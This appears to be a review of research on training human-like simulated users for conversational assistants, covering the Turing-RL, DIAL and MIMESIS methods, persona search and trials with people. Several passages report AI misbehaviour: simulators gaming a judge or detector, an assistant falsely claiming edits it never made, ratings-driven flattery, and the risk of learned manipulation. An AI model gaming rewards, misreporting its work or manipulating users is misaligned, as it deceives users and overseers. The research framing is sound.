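Virtual-Taobao's simulated customers were built from records of real shoppers, and a search engine trained on them increased sales to real customers. Developers of conversational assistants are also trying to base their simulated users on human behaviour. The simplest method is imitation. UserLM-8b, for example, was trained to write the human side of recorded chats. But a chat log contains only one reply to each message, and the same person could have written many others. Newer methods usually start from imitation and add a reward or a constraint based on human data.

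### A reward for passing as a particular person

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reward a simulator for replies that a judge can't tell from a real person's. Their method, Turing-RL, is named after Alan Turing's test of whether an interviewer can tell a machine from a human.

The simulator, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, first learns by imitation. It then receives a real conversation up to the point where the user is about to write, some of that person's earlier conversations, and a short description of the person inferred from them. It writes four candidate replies. A much larger Qwen model compares each candidate with what the person actually wrote and gives a score *s*, from 1 if the recorded reply seems to be the human one to 7 if the candidate does. The reward is

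*r* = (min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 3 gives a reward of 0.33 and a score of 5 gives 0.67, but a score of 7 gives no more reward than a score of 5. The researchers added this cap because in early runs the simulator learned to seem more human to the judge than real humans did.

In a test of the Turing-RL user simulator, 360 people saw pairs of replies, one real and one generated, and were asked which the real user had written. For chats with an assistant, people chose the Turing-RL reply over the real one 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a simulator trained only by imitation. For Reddit comments, the figures were 50% and 41%.

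A perfect simulator would score 50%, because people could only guess. The 57% may be a mild case of the problem the cap was meant to prevent, and with imitation alone, people were already guessing about the chats. People were also fairly weak detectors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat them in most comparisons when given the same choice. In all these tests the simulator wrote one reply to a real conversation, so they don't show whether it stays convincing when it writes every user message. Wang and colleagues did not train an assistant with the simulator.

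### Repeated training against a detector

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, judge the simulator on whole conversations. Most of them work at Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 160,000 sessions from Ash users who had agreed to the research use of their data. A smaller Llama model then learned to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. After each user message *t*, this detector estimates the probability *pₜ* that the session is real, and the message earns the change in the log-odds:

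*rₜ* = log(*pₜ* / (1 − *pₜ*)) − log(*pₜ₋₁* / (1 − *pₜ₋₁*))

A message that lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.2 earns −1.39. For the messages with the lowest rewards, the simulator writes eight alternatives. The researchers pair the best with a bad one, keeping only pairs in which one message made the session look more real and the other made it look less real. They train the simulator to prefer the better message in each pair. Then they train a new detector on the improved simulator's sessions and repeat the cycle, because the simulator could learn to exploit the quirks of a detector that stayed the same.

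In the table, the detector's performance is a correlation between its verdicts and the truth, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Simulator | Detector, turn 1 | Detector, turn 10 | People who picked the real session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.24 | 0.80 | 67% |
| After one round | 0.06 | 0.58 | 64% |
| After two rounds | 0.08 | 0.51 | 56% |
| After three rounds | 0.06 | 0.34 | 55% |

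The simulator's faults show up over several turns. Even after three rounds, the detector did much better at turn 10 than at turn 1, so a test of single replies would have missed most of the faults it found. The 55% result is more impressive because the human judges were team members who already knew the simulators' habits.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the simulator could predict how often a chatbot fails. They ran 14 versions of the chatbot with simulated users, had GPT-5 count the chatbot's mistakes, and compared the rates with those in real sessions. The correlation was 0.53 for the simulator trained only by imitation, 0.82 after two rounds with the detector and 0.78 after three. A Llama model with only a prompt reached 0.63, so imitation training alone did not improve the predictions. Fourteen chatbots are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but comparing failures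 with real sessions is a more useful check than asking whether the simulated users sound human. The researchers left it to future work to train an assistant with the simulator.

### Personas that make customers less cooperative

Another approach changes the simulator's instructions instead of its weights. Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, wrote a program that takes a task, such as returning a pair of shoes, and produces up to ten personas for the customer. Each persona changes how the customer talks and what they hold back, while the goal and the facts stay the same. For example, the customer might answer only one question at a time or leave the order number out of the opening message.

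The program improves by trial and error. Simulated customers with the new personas talk to an agent, and the researchers reduce each conversation to 19 measurements of the customer's messages, such as their length and how often they push back. A classifier estimates how likely these measurements are to come from a person. A second score compares the set of simulated conversations *F* with a set of human ones *H*:

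error = average over *h* in *H* of the distance to the nearest *f* + average over *f* in *F* of the distance to the nearest *h*

The first term is large if some kinds of real customer have no simulated counterpart, and the second is large if some simulated customers resemble no real customer. A language model edits the program based on the best and worst conversations, and the search keeps the best programs of several types.

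The researchers had started the program with four difficult traits, including terseness and frustration. When they started it with only cooperative traits, such as politeness and patience, the search still reached a similar range of behaviour, so the difficult customers were not just a product of the starting list. In a blind test, annotators judged the persona-driven customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the ordinary simulator.

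Chopra and colleagues then trained two copies of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model to imitate successful customer-service conversations. One copy learned only from conversations with the ordinary simulator, and the other from a mixture of conversations with ordinary and persona-driven simulated customers. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the copy trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other. It took unwanted actions in 10.2% of chats, compared with 18.6%.

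The paper reports a 23% relative improvement for the first result, which is an absolute gain of 7 points. With about 120 chats per agent, that difference could easily be due to chance, although the advantage was larger when the researchers compared the agents within the same tasks. The participants also saw cards, written live by a language model, that suggested what to say next and how to behave. They could ignore the cards, but some of the human behaviour in this trial may have come from the model.

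### Keeping self-play close to human play

Researchers can also let both sides learn and penalise them for moving away from human behaviour. Bakhtin and colleagues did this in Diplomacy by subtracting λ · D(π ‖ τ) from each player's payoff, where τ is a model that imitates people. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and *Q*(*a*) is the average payoff from action *a*, the best strategy is

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*) / λ)

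A player starts with probabilities based on how often people choose each action, then shifts them towards the actions that earn more reward. An action that people never take keeps a probability of zero, however much reward it would earn.

The effect on a private convention depends on λ. Take the customer and assistant who must identify an order in the same way, by its full number or its last four digits. Suppose that 90% of people use the full number, but that chance has led the simulated customer to use the last four digits 90% of the time. The odds that the assistant now uses the full number are

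(0.9 / 0.1) · exp((0.1 − 0.9) / λ)

With λ = 1, the odds are about 4 to 1, so the assistant uses the full number 80% of the time even though its partner doesn't. The customer then adapts and goes back to the full number 94% of the time, which returns the pair to the human convention. With λ = 0.1, the assistant uses the full number only 0.3% of the time, and the private convention survives. If λ is very large, both sides just copy people and learn nothing from the reward.

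In conversation, τ could be a simulator trained on human data, which would keep the simulated customer's language close to that of real customers while both sides learn. However, the evidence from play with people comes from a version of Diplomacy without messages. Also, if the training data for the imitation model behind the anchor didn't cover a situation, the model's probabilities there are unreliable, and the penalty still keeps the player close to them.

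### MIMESIS

Phan and colleagues at Meta combined imitation with people's reports of their own thoughts and a reward for difficult behaviour. Their MIMESIS models, from October 2026, have 4 and 9 billion parameters and are based on Qwen3.5.

The models first learned to predict the next human message in 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of conversations. Because these conversations didn't include what people were thinking, the models largely stopped reasoning before they answered. On one benchmark, the larger model's typical reasoning shrank from 540 words to 56, and its accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.7%.

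The researchers then used ThoughtTrace, a set of 2,155 conversations in which people explained why they had sent each message and what they thought of the reply. MIMESIS learned to write a private thought of this kind before each message. The larger model's accuracy on the benchmark recovered to 63.0% in the finished version.

GPT-5.6 also searched the ThoughtTrace conversations for ways people make an assistant's job harder, then merged its findings into 13 behaviours. The most common, at 41% of cases, was judging an answer by a standard the person had never mentioned. Others included adding requirements late, refusing to answer a clarifying question, and insisting on something after hearing that it was impossible.

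In the last stage, MIMESIS practised these behaviours by reinforcement learning, alongside 23 other tasks. It played customers who contacted a frozen support agent, with one assigned behaviour or, in a third of cases, none. A judge scored whether the behaviour appeared (*e*), whether it came at a suitable moment (*p*), how natural the customer seemed (*n*) and whether the customer kept to the facts of the case (*c*):

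*r* = (2*e* + 1.5*p* + *n* + 0.5*c*) / 5

The reward was halved if the customer announced the behaviour instead of showing it, with lines such as "as a frustrated customer, I will now...". At the start, 41% of the larger model's conversations had this fault. Keeping to the facts of the case counts for only a tenth of the reward, so a customer who contradicts them can still score well.

#### How hard its customers are to serve

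The paper's main evidence that ordinary simulators are too easy on agents comes from τ-bench. The paper reports that the same GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of cases with human users and in 82.4% to 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. The human users were acting out the benchmark's tasks, not bringing problems of their own.

The human figure is identical to the one the Carnegie Mellon researchers obtained with an older agent, GPT-5.2, and Phan and colleagues describe no new trial with people. If they took the figure from that study, part of the 19-to-21-point gap reflects a better agent rather than easier simulated customers. The direction of the result is still credible, because most general-purpose simulators also made the tasks easier when GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

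MIMESIS came much closer to the human success rates. Across groups of tasks of similar difficulty, the larger version's average error was 0.069, compared with 0.188 when GPT-5.5 played the customer. But its communication style was slightly less human than GPT-5.5's on the same benchmark. In another test, a judge could tell its conversations from real ones about 89% of the time.

One retail task shows how training a simulated user to be difficult can go too far. The customer wants a cheaper desk lamp and is reluctant to share personal information. The human participant asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave them. GPT-5.5, playing the same customer, gave them as soon as the agent asked. The larger MIMESIS model repeatedly refused and finally asked for a transfer, so the agent could not succeed. An assistant trained with many such customers could learn that asking for identification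 is pointless.

#### Assistants trained with it

The researchers then froze MIMESIS and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen agent by reinforcement learning. They trained a second copy of the agent the same way, with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested both agents in eight environments, three of them not used in training, with nine simulated users that neither agent had trained with. The agent trained with MIMESIS had a higher average score with each of the nine users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Its mean score was 29.5, compared with 26.1 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5.

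No people took part in this test, and Phan and colleagues state that transfer to human users is untested. On the customer-service tasks, the agent trained with MIMESIS did better with five of the nine users, equally well with two and worse with two. Every agent scored zero on persuasion with one test user, Claude Opus 5, because it refused to play someone whose mind the agent was trying to change.

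A further method, coached self-distillation, uses the simulator's private thoughts. After a conversation, a coaching model reads what the simulated user thought of a reply and writes a short note on how to improve it. A copy of the agent that can read the note then goes back over the reply, and each word gets a weight:

weight = sigmoid(β · [log π(word | conversation, note) − log π(word | conversation)])

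The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how steep it is. Words that the note makes more likely get more weight in training. The finished agent never sees a note or a thought. Training this way raised the mean score from 29.5 to 31.1, and scores again improved for all nine simulated users.

### Assistants that people have tried

Microsoft's CollabLLM tested an assistant on people after training it with a much simpler simulator. The assistant was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a separate, frozen GPT-4o-mini played the user from a prompt. To score a reply, the researchers simulated several continuations of the conversation and averaged their rewards:

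*R* = task result − min(λ · tokens, 1) + judge's rating

The second term penalises long conversations, and the judge rates qualities such as engagement. In simulated tests on documents, looking a few turns ahead worked better than rewarding only the immediate reply.

In the trial, 201 people wrote documents with CollabLLM, an ordinary version of the same model, or that ordinary version instructed to ask questions. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. According to Microsoft's summary, people finished 129 seconds sooner with CollabLLM than with the better of the other two.

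This seems to conflict with the trial by Suh and colleagues, in which training a model with a basic prompted simulator did not benefit the 283 participants. The two studies differ in their models and rewards, and CollabLLM's penalty for length may have removed unnecessary text that people would otherwise have had to read. Neither alternative in Microsoft's trial was trained on the same reward without a simulated user, so the trial shows that the full training method helped people, but not how much the simulation contributed. It also shows that an unrealistic simulator can be good enough for some purposes.

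Google's medical system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) has gone furthest towards clinical use. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), researchers trained it in a self-play environment that simulated consultations and gave automatic feedback. They then ran a blinded trial in which trained actors played patients from 149 scenarios and consulted both AMIE and a primary care doctor by text chat. Specialists rated AMIE higher than the doctors on 28 of 32 measures. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), 20 actors held 210 consultations, half with AMIE and half with doctors, and three specialists evaluated each one.

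A pilot study in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) moved the actors to live video. Automatic scoring gave AMIE 81.7% and the doctors 72.5% for taking a history. It gave AMIE 70.4% and the doctors 55.0% for observing and examining the patient. The uncertainty ranges overlapped in both cases.

Actors make good test patients for comparing AMIE with doctors because they present the same case to both. They are a weaker guide to how the public would manage with the system. An actor has studied the symptoms, whereas many participants in the Oxford study by Bean and colleagues left out important facts, such as where the pain was. These trials also don't isolate the effect of self-play, since they compare the finished system with doctors rather than with a version trained without the simulated consultations.

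*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) then tested AMIE with real patients, who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every conversation live, ready to step in for safety, and the patient's own doctor received the transcript before the visit. This design can show what patients with real symptoms say to AMIE and how often a supervisor has to interrupt, but not how AMIE would perform unsupervised.

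### What each test can show

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Realism score for the simulator | Whether simulated users write or behave like the people in a dataset | Whether an assistant learns anything useful from them |
| Held-out simulators | Whether an assistant's gain survives a change of user | Faults that the training and test users share |
| Trial with people | Whether people get better results, on the tasks and measures chosen | Rare users, slow effects, and people with more at stake |
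| Monitoring after release | How the assistant behaves with people who have their own problems | Harm that neither the users nor the developers notice |

Realism scores are the easiest to collect and the least informative about the assistant. They also vary with what is measured, and MIMESIS, for example, does well on difficulty but less well on style. Task difficulty is probably the better guide for training, because it affects which attempts succeed and therefore earn a reward.

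Held-out simulators test the assistant itself, but success with nine language models is weaker evidence than it seems if all nine are more patient than people. In Suh's study, one assistant scored much better with a held-out simulator, but people didn't notice an improvement. Of the first three tests, only a trial with people can settle whether the training helped them. Even then, much depends on the setting, because someone playing a customer from a card, as in τ-bench, doesn't need the money back.

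Monitoring after release covers the people and problems that a trial leaves out. Zhu and colleagues could check their simulator's predictions only because they had records of the chatbot's failures with real users. But monitoring finds a problem only after users have met it, and only if the company measures it. User ratings helped cause the flattery in GPT-4o, so watching those ratings alone would not have exposed it. AMIE's supervised chats are a useful step in between, since they involve real patients but allow a doctor to intervene.

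### What realism does not fix

A simulator trained on human conversations learns from particular people using particular assistants at a particular time. Ash's records come from English-speaking users of one mental health chatbot who agreed to share their data. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that their personas can only be as human-like as the conversations they are based on. People who are used to a chatbot that forgets the start of a conversation may repeat themselves, and a simulator trained on their messages will keep repeating itself even with an assistant that remembers everything.

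More data of the same kind won't show how people react to things no earlier assistant has tried. Dann and colleagues propose deliberately searching for these gaps. They prove that finding the policy on which a simulator is most misleading is a reinforcement learning problem, with the simulator's error at each step as the reward. The developer can then collect real data where the errors are and correct the simulator. In simple control tasks, this reduced errors in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. In conversation, it would mean having people talk to an assistant chosen because their reactions to it are hard to predict, so they should be volunteers and the stakes should be low.

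A faithful simulated user also misses mistakes that people miss. Phan and colleagues describe a conversation in which an assistant told someone learning English that it had added missing commas, when it had not. The real learner thanked it, and so did MIMESIS. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, playing the same learner, all noticed that something was wrong. MIMESIS was the more realistic user, but if the user's approval had been the reward, training with MIMESIS would have rewarded the false claim, and training with the other models probably wouldn't have. As simulated users become more realistic, the reward needs to depend less on their approval.

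The same reasoning applies to manipulation. Manipulative tactics learned on an unrealistic simulated user may fail on people, but those learned on a simulated user with people's real weaknesses are more likely to work after release. Coached self-distillation could add to this risk because it trains the assistant to respond to thoughts the user has not expressed.

This is an inference, and the results so far neither confirm nor refute it. On the persuasion tasks, agents trained with MIMESIS were more persuasive than agents trained with GPT-5.5 with all eight usable simulated users. But training with GPT-5.5 had made the agent less persuasive than before, and the agent trained with MIMESIS was more persuasive than the untrained one with only four of the eight. Phan and colleagues did not measure manipulation, and they warn that a higher reward does not guarantee that users benefit. To test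 the inference, researchers would have to train one copy of an assistant with a more realistic simulated user and another copy with a less realistic one, then measure how often each misled people.
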